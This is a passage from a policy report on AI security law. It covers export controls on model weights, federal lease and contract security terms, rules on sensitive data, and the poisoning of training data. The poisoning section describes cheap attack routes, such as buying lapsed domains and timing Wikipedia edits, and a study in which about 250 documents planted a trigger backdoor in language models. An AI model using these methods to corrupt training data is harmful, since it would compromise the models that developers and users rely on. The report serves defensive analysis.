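A second objection is to the use of a private letter. Hoefer warns that a series of individual decisions can begin to act as a rule before anyone has written one or asked for public comment. The department can fairly answer that a rule takes months and a dangerous model may need attention the same day. As a compromise, Mondaq suggests that BIS could use an existing temporary classification, 0Y521, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know before a release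 whether they needed a licence.

By attaching its November 2026 licence requirement to chips, BIS avoided having to defend the claim that using a model is an export.

### Whether weights are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, especially its power to require permission before publication. Whether this protects model weights is an open question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections either way.

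The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. That protection doesn't rule out all control, and Hoefer treats the government's power to control intangible code as settled since those disputes.

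Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading a trillion weights. The government can therefore describe weights as a machine stored as a file. But a digital recording of a song is also a long list of numbers that nobody can read, and the Constitution protects it. The song does express something its maker intended, which is harder to claim for numbers that a training process has adjusted automatically.

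The objection is strongest when a developer wants to publish weights, especially as part of research. It is much weaker for a private sale to one foreign company, which resembles an ordinary export of technology. The June letter falls somewhere between these cases, because Anthropic wasn't publishing anything, but its customers could argue that they had lost access to information and a tool for writing.

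When American courts have allowed officials to license speech in advance, they have generally required clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. The June letter would fall well short on clear standards and prompt review. Adding these protections to a future licensing system would slow it down a little but make it fairer to developers, even if courts decide that weights are not speech.

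### Whether anyone can control published weights

A developer cannot recall model weights once they have been published or stolen. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts this but argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the chain. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

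Controls are most effective before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. BIS could treat posting weights on a public website as an export, as it did with strong encryption code in the 1990s. That would close the loophole that lets a developer publish weights it is barred from selling to a company in Brazil, but it would also raise the strongest free-speech concerns.

After a model's weights are published, the government can still restrict the chips needed to run a large model or pressure websites that host the files, but neither measure removes the copies people already have. Chip controls work best against the largest models, which need expensive servers, and hosting restrictions work best against casual users.

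Foreign releases are a bigger problem for such controls. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. The National Law Review reports that the US government's AI centre judged it comparable overall to an American model about six months older. Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A ban on American open-weight releases would not affect those models and might send more users to them.

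An American control on publication would therefore be useful mainly for models well ahead of anything already available to download. For capabilities that anyone can already download, it would burden American developers and provide very little protection. If foreign open-weight models remain about six months behind, the control would delay the spread of a given capability by about that long. The delay could be worthwhile if software companies used it to fix flaws that the new model can find.

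## Security terms attached to US federal land, money and contracts

A developer that trains in the United States, sells only to Americans and employs no foreign nationals is largely outside export law. The federal government can still get such a company to accept security terms in exchange for something the company wants. The government owns large sites with good power connections, its laboratories hold scientific data that nobody else has, and it buys a lot of software.

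An agency acting as a regulator needs legal authority for every duty it imposes. Under Executive Order 14110, for example, BIS could ask developers how they protected their weights but couldn't require them to improve that protection. When an agency leases out land, it mostly needs the tenant to agree to its terms. Leasing law, purchasing law and the Constitution set some limits on those terms, but within them an agency can ask for conditions that Congress might take years to pass, such as a veto over investors, and can tailor them to a single building.

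A company can turn down a federal lease and build on private land, so the government's bargaining power depends on how much the company wants the deal. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. They evidently wanted the government as a customer for reasons other than that year's revenue. A developer that serves only consumers and uses its own data centres would have no reason to accept any of the terms below.

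### Federal sites under Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It told the Defense and Energy Departments to each identify at least three sites, if possible, where private companies could build frontier AI data centres. It defined these as data centres that could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched the best of its day in either performance or the computation used to train it. The definition set no fixed number of operations, so it wouldn't go out of date, but companies near the threshold could dispute whether their data centres qualified.

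Tenants had to pay market rent and all construction costs, and to buy enough new clean electricity to match their use hour by hour. The main benefit for them was speed. Agencies were to handle permits for these sites first and aim to issue all of them by the end of 2025, so that the data centres could run at full capacity two years later. A company facing a long wait for permits and a grid connection might have accepted strict security terms in order to build sooner.

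Security came up at every stage of the process.

| Stage | Security duty on the developer | Responsible agencies | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | Submit a plan of "lab-security measures", including rules on access by people and materials | Defense and Energy | Bidding to open by 31 March 2025 and close within 30 days |
| Selection | Show what security it proposes and that it can carry it out | Defense and Energy | Winners by 30 June 2025 |
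| Lease | Follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security | NIST and its AI Safety Institute choose the standards | Lease framework by 30 June 2025 |
| Operation | Meet stricter safeguards for computing hardware, including FedRAMP's high-impact standards | Defense writes regulations; Energy imposes substantively the same terms on its own sites | Within a year of the order |

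The order defined lab-security measures as steps against threats to the data centre's operation, threats to the integrity of what it holds, and unauthorised access. This definition covers all three kinds of loss in the table at the start of the report, whereas Executive Order 14110 did not cover all three for the training process.

The lease standards had to explicitly protect model weights, along with buildings, equipment and data. They applied to anything a tenant made or kept at the site, and to anything that resulted from work done there. On a literal reading, weights trained on federal land would have stayed under the standards after the developer copied them to its own data centre in another state. Companies would probably have disputed that reading, because they usually want to run a finished model in many places.

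Some of the other terms went beyond protection against theft. Tenants had to report who was investing in the site and in the models running there, and limit the involvement of anyone the Secretary of Defense or Energy objected to on national security grounds. They also had to sign an agreement letting the AI Safety Institute study and evaluate their models for security risks. No federal statute required frontier developers to do this at the time.

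The timetable was the weak point. Bidders had to describe their security before NIST had chosen the standards, and NIST could only choose from "available" ones, none of them written for model weights. The order required the institute to develop guidelines for frontier training but set no date for them. The target for starting construction was 1 January 2026, two weeks before the Defense Department's hardware regulations were due. Those regulations should have come first, because shielded rooms and separate networks are much cheaper to include in the plans than to add to a finished building.

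The order also provided little enforcement. It required the Defense Department's regulations to include penalties, but those regulations covered computing hardware. For model weights, it named no inspector and left the two departments to enforce the lease as any landlord would. Security was one of 16 considerations in choosing the winners, and the order did not say how much it should count. The two departments had to include the lease terms only as far as these suited national security or the public interest, so they could have left some out without breaching the order.

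### What replaced the order

President Trump left the order in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318. The new order speeds up federal permits for large data centres, generally those with at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. It still provides for building on federal land but drops the earlier terms on model weights, investors and model testing.

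Order 14318 makes leases of military land subject to security and the protection of forces on the base. These conditions mainly protect the base from its tenant. An officer applying them might refuse a data centre overlooking a runway, but would have no particular reason to ask how many of the tenant's employees can copy the model weights.

The Energy Department asked industry about 16 possible sites in April 2025. The day after the revocation, it named four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It then invited proposals for each site separately. The revocation removed the president's instruction to include terms on model weights in leases, but the department can still ask for them. It also has good reason to vet people who enter the sites, since all four have a nuclear history and some still handle nuclear material.

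Order 14141 would have required companies at different sites to follow standards chosen by the same body, and an outsider could have compared their leases with the order. Without that common text, the terms now depend on each negotiation. A nuclear site's own security doesn't make up for this, because fences and armed guards don't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

### Secure computing for the government's own work

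Another group of documents deals with AI that the government uses or helps to build. The oldest is National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. It gave protection tasks to agencies and none directly to companies. The intelligence agencies were to treat foreign spying on American AI developers as a priority. Within 180 days, the Director of National Intelligence and several departments were to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them.

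The memorandum also directed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would give the investor access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or similar secrets. The instruction would therefore have given developers a reason to think about protecting their training methods only if they wanted foreign investment.

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a review of all national security memoranda issued under Biden. The current instruction for data centres is NSPM-11, a memorandum issued in June 2026. Like its predecessor, it gives the government no direct power over a developer that declines to cooperate.

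The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day as Order 14318, proposed new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST were to write them with industry. The plan's rationale was that the government will run AI on some of its most sensitive data, so these data centres must withstand attacks by the most capable states, as RAND's SL5 also requires.

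The proposal covers buildings where military and intelligence agencies use AI. This makes it more realistic, because RAND thinks an SL5 data centre for running finished models is feasible with proven technology. But it leaves out the training cluster, where the weights are most exposed. If a commercial developer trains a model on an ordinary cluster and delivers a copy to a secure military building, a spy can still take the weights from the cluster. The building protects the government's questions and the model's answers, which the agencies care about most, but it does little to keep the model itself out of foreign hands.

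For commercial developers, the plan only said that agencies should help them guard their work against hackers and insiders. Such a plan has no legal force until an agency turns it into a contract or rule.

Companies must meet security terms to take part in the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The program is meant to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data sets and use them to train models for research. The department must set uniform cybersecurity standards for outsiders who use its data, models and computers. It vets these users before giving them access, and they must comply with rules on classified information, privacy and exports.

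The programme attracts developers mostly with its data, some of which comes from decades of experiments that no company could repeat. A developer has to accept the department's rules to use the data, but those rules apply only to work done inside the programme. It can keep training its main commercial model elsewhere under whatever security it likes. The order also left the department to write the actual standards, and the requirement for "stringent" security will mean little until they are written.

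### Defence contracts

Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025. Section 1512 required the Defense Department to set a department-wide policy within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, for protecting its own AI systems from threats such as tampering, data leaks and hidden instructions that hijack a model.

Section 1513 requires the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for companies that develop, run, store or host AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning and other supply-chain risks, tampering, and theft or accidental exposure. It builds on NIST publications and on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's scheme for checking how contractors protect sensitive information. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which attackers are most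 likely to want. The department had to send Congress a progress report by the same June date.

The section's definition of AI is unusually complete. It includes source code, model weights, and the methods, algorithms and data used in development. The definition therefore covers three of the four assets in the opening table, and the physical security requirement covers the fourth.

Section 1513 would go further than the department's existing scheme, which protects government information that a contractor holds. It would protect the contractor's own product. If a developer sells the Pentagon the same model it offers to the public, securing only the military copy is of limited use, because a thief could take identical weights from the servers that handle the public's requests. To protect the weights properly, the developer would have to secure every copy, including those unrelated to defence,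 so a purchasing rule could raise security across the whole company.

The developer could avoid that by selling the Pentagon a separate version, perhaps an older one, and applying the strict rules only to it, or it could decide that the contract isn't worth the trouble. The department therefore has to choose requirements that protect the weights without driving away the few companies whose models it wants. A framework also doesn't bind any supplier until the department puts it into its purchasing rules or contracts.

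### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, already uses clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October 2026 and the resulting contracts, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Companies on GSA's long-running schedules, from which agencies order at agreed prices, get it through periodic updates.

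GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own purchasing regulations. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause remains agency policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. GSA can therefore drop the clause quickly for future contracts.

GSA narrowed the clause considerably during drafting. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities of every kind. It also banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities, a ban that industry criticized, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). In June, GSA removed the ban and limited the clause to large language models. The June version received more than 75 comments.

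The clause now applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. An agency that orders a chatbot for its staff meets both conditions. A consultant who uses a chatbot in her own office to tidy up a report for the agency does not, although other terms in her contract may limit what she can paste into it. Word processors are harder to classify, because the clause expressly covers document tools built around a language model but excludes products in which the model is incidental, and a software update can move a product from one group to the other.

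### What the clause protects

GSA's AI contracting clause protects the government's data, meaning what agencies submit and what the model returns. Contractors must keep this data on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised cloud services, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing. They must separate it from other customers' data and may not train models on it without express permission. They must delete it when the contract ends. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the deletion must include backups, search indexes and any weights fine-tuned for the government.

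The contractor keeps its rights in its ordinary model weights, and the law firms' accounts describe no duty to protect those weights for their own sake. The duty to report incidents applies when an incident affects a model used for the contract and may affect the secrecy, integrity or availability of government data. If a foreign spy copied the entire base model but touched no government data, the contractor probably wouldn't have to report it under this clause. GSA has written a decent data protection clause, but anyone who wants to use the government's purchasing power to protect frontier models will have to look to section 1513.

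A new definition, "government usage context", covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, alone or together, how the government works. For instance, if an agency's staff suddenly send hundreds of questions about one small port, the pattern may give away an operation even if no single question does. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) traces the idea to Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who proposed a similar test in July. The definition is in tension with another change. According to Mondaq, the final text excludes metadata and logs from the model's "outputs", but such a pattern would show in the logs, so a cautious contractor will protect them anyway.

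The clause also contains terms that have little to do with security. The government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she wasn't sure what the last phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to turn away companies whose content they dislike. A law that fined developers for ideological content would immediately face a First Amendment problem. The government has much more freedom as a customer to choose what it buys, and it can use that bargaining power for purposes that aren't sensible.

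### Subcontractors and deadlines

Often one company trains an AI model, another hosts it and a third builds the application. A flow-down requirement obliges the main contractor to put the government's terms into its contracts with the others. The June draft had separate terms for four roles in the supply chain. GSA dropped them, and the duties now apply to any subcontractor that helps design, develop, deploy or operate the system and handles government data while doing so. Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who made the model, and GSA more or less agreed. Mondaq points out that the final text still mentions the four roles without defining them, which looks like an editing mistake.

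Contractors are exempt from passing down the terms on foreign origin and control for a "fully open" model, one whose developer has published its design, weights, code and data. FedScoop notes that the exemption doesn't cover models with only their weights published. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can look for planted data only if they can see the data. But few leading models are that open, so the exemption will mostly help with smaller components.

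The contractor must also give notice of various events by the deadlines below. The deadlines come from Legal 500, except the one for weakened safeguards, which comes from FedScoop.

| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| The contractor plans a material change, such as replacing the model | 30 calendar days before |
| The model's provider announces that it will retire the model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
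| A change materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse | 7 calendar days |
| The contractor learns of a material violation of the clause | 72 hours after it actually knows |
| An incident may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

After an incident, the contractor must also preserve evidence for 90 days. Mondaq welcomes a provision that avoids duplicate reports. For systems with FedRAMP authorisation, a report made under other federal rules also meets the contractor's reporting requirement if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets it at the same time.

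The government can suspend use of the model whenever it likes. It can also end the contract for cause and charge the contractor for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order, the maximum charge is $500,000, which could ruin a small reseller but would matter little to a large developer.

Reactions to the final text have been fairly positive. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also sees improvements but told Will that several parts could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

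### A reseller that cannot inspect its model

A company of 20 people might sell an agency an application that answers staff questions about benefits rules by sending each question over the internet to a frontier model on the model developer's servers. The company wrote the application but has never seen the model's weights, its training data or the developer's security logs. Such arrangements are common. In August 2025, FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* described how AI companies were reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited for their own FedRAMP approval.

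The clause plainly applies, since the agency is buying a language model system and the agency's data goes directly into the model. Legal 500 concludes that a contractor stays responsible even when it doesn't control the model. It is unclear how many of the clause's requirements the company can meet.

| Duty | What the reseller can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data in authorised services | Check that the service has FedRAMP authorisation | Confirmation that data doesn't go elsewhere |
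| Keep data out of training | Write the ban into the contract | Honest compliance |
| Report incidents | Watch its own application | Prompt warning of break-ins |
| Report weaker safeguards or worse answers | Run the same test questions regularly | Notice of changes the tests miss |
| Disclose changes made for a foreign government | Ask | A truthful answer |
| Delete data at the end | Delete its own copies | Proof that the developer deleted the rest |

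Almost everything in the right-hand column is a promise that the reseller can't verify. GSA has made some allowance for this. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) had objected that the March draft made contractors responsible for outside providers that might not be their subcontractors. Contractors now have to use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and can show this with the subcontractors' signed statements and existing audit papers. A reseller that collects these documents has probably met the vetting requirement. The agency receives these assurances, but nobody in the chain may have examined the developer's security for this contract.

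Late notice from the developer can also delay the report to the agency. Suppose the developer finds an intruder on a Monday and tells the reseller a week later. If the 72 hours run from the reseller's own discovery, the agency may not hear until Thursday, ten days after the developer found the intruder. If the developer has accepted the same duty in its contract with the reseller, the clock should start on the first Monday. The reseller's most useful protection is therefore a supply contract that requires the developer to notify it in well under 72 hours.

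A reseller with 20 employees may not be able to get a frontier developer to change its standard terms, because a developer with thousands of business customers has little reason to rewrite them for such a small company. GSA's clause overrides conflicting commercial terms in the agency's contract, but it can't change the developer's separate agreement with the reseller without the developer's consent. If the developer refuses, the reseller has to find another model or give up the sale.

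*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the new definition of a subcontractor includes only firms that process, transmit or handle government data. If a cloud company runs the model and the developer never receives government data, the cloud company is a subcontractor but the developer isn't. This is good for secrecy, because fewer companies hold the data, but bad for integrity. If somebody poisoned the training data or altered the weights before delivery, the developer is the company most likely to find out, and the clause gives the reseller no requirements to pass down to it. The reseller's test questions would catch a general decline in quality but not a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase.

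GSA could solve much of this by dealing with the developers directly. It added OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's products to its schedule in 2025, so it already has a way of contracting for their models. If it obtained incident warnings, notice of changes and a right to audit from each major developer once, resellers could rely on those terms instead of each asking for their own. A developer could still refuse, but refusing the whole federal government would be harder than refusing a small reseller.

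## Requirements for training data: secrecy, integrity and content

"Training data security" can require a developer to stop others from taking sensitive data, stop anyone from altering the data, or keep forbidden content out of it. A data set can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, a developer could keep medical records away from every foreign government without noticing that someone had planted false entries in them. A collection of web pages could pass a content check and still teach the model a backdoor.

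| Duty | Main text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive data from the wrong recipients | US Justice Department rule, 28 CFR part 202 | Binding, but only on certain deals with foreigners |
| Keep the data unaltered | Guidance from NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies | Voluntary |
| Keep the data unaltered | Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
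| Keep forbidden content out | China's TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 | Formally technical standards, but regulators use them when companies register a service |

### Sensitive data and six foreign countries

A Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 limits deals that give certain foreign countries access to Americans' sensitive data. It carries out an order that President Biden signed in February 2024 under emergency powers, so a later president could end it without Congress. President Trump has kept it so far. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still listed the rule in July 2026 under *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

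CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for researchers at a Colorado medical campus, lists the six countries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule also applies to what it calls "covered persons": companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by those countries or their residents, and most people who live there.

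*Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025) applies mainly to "bulk" data. The threshold for "bulk" depends on the type of data.

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other human "omic" data, such as measurements of proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
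| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

Removing names or encrypting the files doesn't change the count. All of an American company's deals with the same foreign buyer over 12 months count together, so it can't avoid the limit by selling a data set in five batches. If a set contains several types of data, the lowest limit applies. The health records of 5,000 patients are below the limit for health data, but if the set also includes face scans of those patients, the limit is 1,000 and the set counts as bulk.

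The rule bans selling or licensing bulk data to covered persons, as well as any commercial deal that gives them access to bulk human omic data. Other employment, supply and investment agreements are allowed if the American company meets CISA's security requirements, which include measures to keep the covered person from reading the data. The Justice Department ignores protections such as encryption when it decides whether a deal involves access, so a company can't use them to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

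### What the rule means for a training set

The following hypothetical cases show how the rule treats common ways of sharing training data.

| Deal | Result |
|---|---|
| Selling 20,000 Americans' health records to an AI laboratory in Beijing | Prohibited |
| Selling the same records to a laboratory in Berlin with no ties to the six countries | Allowed if the contract bans resale to covered persons |
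| Paying a company in Shenzhen to label the records | Allowed if the American company meets CISA's security requirements |
| Paying the same company to label 200 Americans' genomes | Prohibited |
| Letting a Chinese citizen who works in California use either set | Generally outside the rule |
| Exchanging genome data with a researcher in Shanghai for a joint paper, without payment | Generally outside the rule |

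In the Berlin case, the American seller must report a known or suspected breach of the resale ban within 14 days of learning about it. The seller has no easy way to discover a breach, since a buyer that secretly passes the data on is unlikely to disclose it.

In the California case, the data rule does the opposite of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which restricted foreign employees even inside the United States. The rule treats anyone in the United States as an American unless the Attorney General has named that person individually. This makes it easier for laboratories to follow, but gives less protection against insiders. In the Shanghai case, the exchange would be a prohibited sale if a Chinese university had paid for the research with a grant that required the American to share the data.

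The rule can also treat a model as a way of passing on its training data. In one of the Justice Department's examples, the American subsidiary of a company from one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health records. The chatbot can repeat some of those records in its answers, and the subsidiary sells subscriptions to it worldwide, including to its parent company. The department considers this a prohibited sale because the subsidiary knew, or should have known, that customers could extract the data.

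A developer that trains on bulk medical or financial records therefore needs to test whether its model repeats them before selling access to covered persons. The example doesn't specify how often the model would have to repeat records, or how hard a customer would have to try to extract them, for the rule to apply. The same reasoning presumably applies to selling the weights, since the buyer can make as many attempts as it likes.

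The rule excludes data lawfully available in widely distributed media, so it does not cover most of the text that developers collect from the web. It may still cover data derived from public material. In another of the department's examples, a company turns public photos into face scans to train facial-recognition software. The company must meet the security requirements before hiring a project manager who lives in one of the six countries.

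A bigger gap is that this rule doesn't cover ordinary theft. A developer that has no deals with foreigners could keep a million medical records on an unprotected server without breaking the rule, although health privacy law or the developer's contract with the hospital might forbid that. The GSA clause doesn't cover this case either, because it protects only the government's own data.

Genomic data has some extra protection. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, controls access to large collections of human genomes. Since January 2025, it has required approved users to follow NIST SP 800-171, and in April 2025 it ended access for institutions in the six countries. NIH has also warned researchers against sharing generative models trained on this data, because a model might reveal it. These are conditions of access, so they don't bind a company that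 collects its own genomic data.

Both sets of rules protect people's privacy and keep data about Americans from foreign governments. They don't cover the genomes of dangerous viruses, which a developer could use to train a model that helps design a weapon. Many of these genomes are in public databases.

### How attackers alter training data

An attacker can often change what a model learns without breaking into the developer's network, because much of the data comes from websites that anyone can edit or buy. A 2023 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two cheap methods. One works because many image data sets are lists of web addresses rather than files. When the owner of an address lets it lapse, someone else can buy it and put up different pictures, which every developer that later uses the list will download. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), buying enough addresses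 to poison a data set effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost only $60.

The other method uses Wikipedia, which publishes a complete copy of itself twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits a page shortly before a copy is made can get the change into it, even if volunteers correct the live page an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

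NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on such attacks in May 2025. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, but it also advises the companies that build the models. Compliance is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

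The agencies recommend roughly the following steps:

- Record where each item came from, and every later change, in a signed database that allows additions but no silent edits.
- Calculate a hash for each file. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
- Have whoever revises the data sign the new version, using signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge.
- Encrypt the data, keep it on certified storage devices and limit who can reach it.
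- Check the database's certificate when a training run opens it. If the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

The last step could be expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $200,000 for every hour it sits idle, so a developer will want to avoid false alarms. Stopping is still much cheaper than finishing a month of training on altered data.

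Each check works against some attacks and misses others.

| Attack | What helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a lapsed web address | Comparing each download with the hash recorded when the list was made | Anything planted before then |
| Editing Wikipedia just before it makes a copy | Copying pages in random order, or holding back edits for review | False edits that look right to a reviewer |
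| Posting poisoned pages for a crawler to find | Using an item only if many separate websites carry it | Attackers who control many websites |
| Changing data after the developer has stored it | Signed records of every change | A change signed by a dishonest employee |

Hashes and signatures show that the data hasn't changed since someone recorded it, but not that it was clean to begin with, which is the main problem with pages taken straight from the web. The agencies suggest looking for agreement between websites, for example by using a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. This may work for pictures of famous buildings, but most of the books, articles and forum posts that a language model learns from appear only once, so a developer that applied this rule to them would throw away much of its best material.

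NSA and its partners call the filtering of web data a "best-effort endeavor" and say that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it. They advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled data for now. They also want suppliers to certify that their data sets and models are free from *known* compromised data, which a supplier could truthfully do without ever having looked for any.

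### The binding version in Europe

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to protect them against poisoning. The makers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data and on ready-made components used in training, such as a model that another company has already trained. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

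The American guidance gives engineers specific steps to follow, though it is voluntary. Companies can be fined for violating Article 15, but it doesn't mention hashes, signatures or records of origin, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to dispute what it requires. A regulator could combine the two by treating the guidance as evidence of what an appropriate measure is.

Article 15 also doesn't apply to a general-purpose model by itself. If a small company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's frontier model, it has to deal with the risk that the model is poisoned, even though it has probably never seen the training data. A reseller under the GSA clause has much the same problem, and the practical answer is again to get promises from the developer.

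### How many documents it takes

Until recently, researchers usually measured poisoning as a share of the training data. An earlier study had planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of it. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to supply more documents. On this view, frontier models were becoming safer from poisoning as they grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

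Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

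The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The last column of the table below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would have needed to control 0.1% of the data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents in 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
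| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

For the largest model, 250 documents were enough, whereas the older assumption implied about 155,000. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, or much faster with a language model's help. It is harder to get a developer to collect the pages and to get them past its filters.

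Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

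This weakens one piece of advice in the May 2025 guidance, which came out five months before the experiments. The agencies suggest adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. They limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 among millions of documents is surely few, and extra clean data didn't help in the experiments. The agencies also tell operators that abrupt changes in a model's performance are more likely to mean an attack than gradual ones, but a backdoor of this kind doesn't affect performance until somebody types the trigger.

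The result may not apply to larger models or more complex attacks. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. If the number held for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need only about one token in 24 million, but nobody has shown that it does. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and an attack that makes a coding agent insert a security flaw in one company's software might need far more examples.

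Most importantly, the researchers didn't test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier work on whether backdoors survive is inconclusive. The experiments therefore show that the first step of an attack takes few resources, but not whether an outsider could carry one through to a finished product.

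Better filters may not be enough. Souly and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wassim Bouaziz and others in which a model learned planted responses to certain prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in its training data. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases would not detect this kind of attack.

### China's content standards

China has the most detailed numerical requirements for training data, but they mostly concern the data's content rather than its protection. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the standards use it for everything from stolen data to political content. The drafters used "security" in their own English title for their main standard. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety", because the text is more about preventing unwanted output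 than about stopping attackers.

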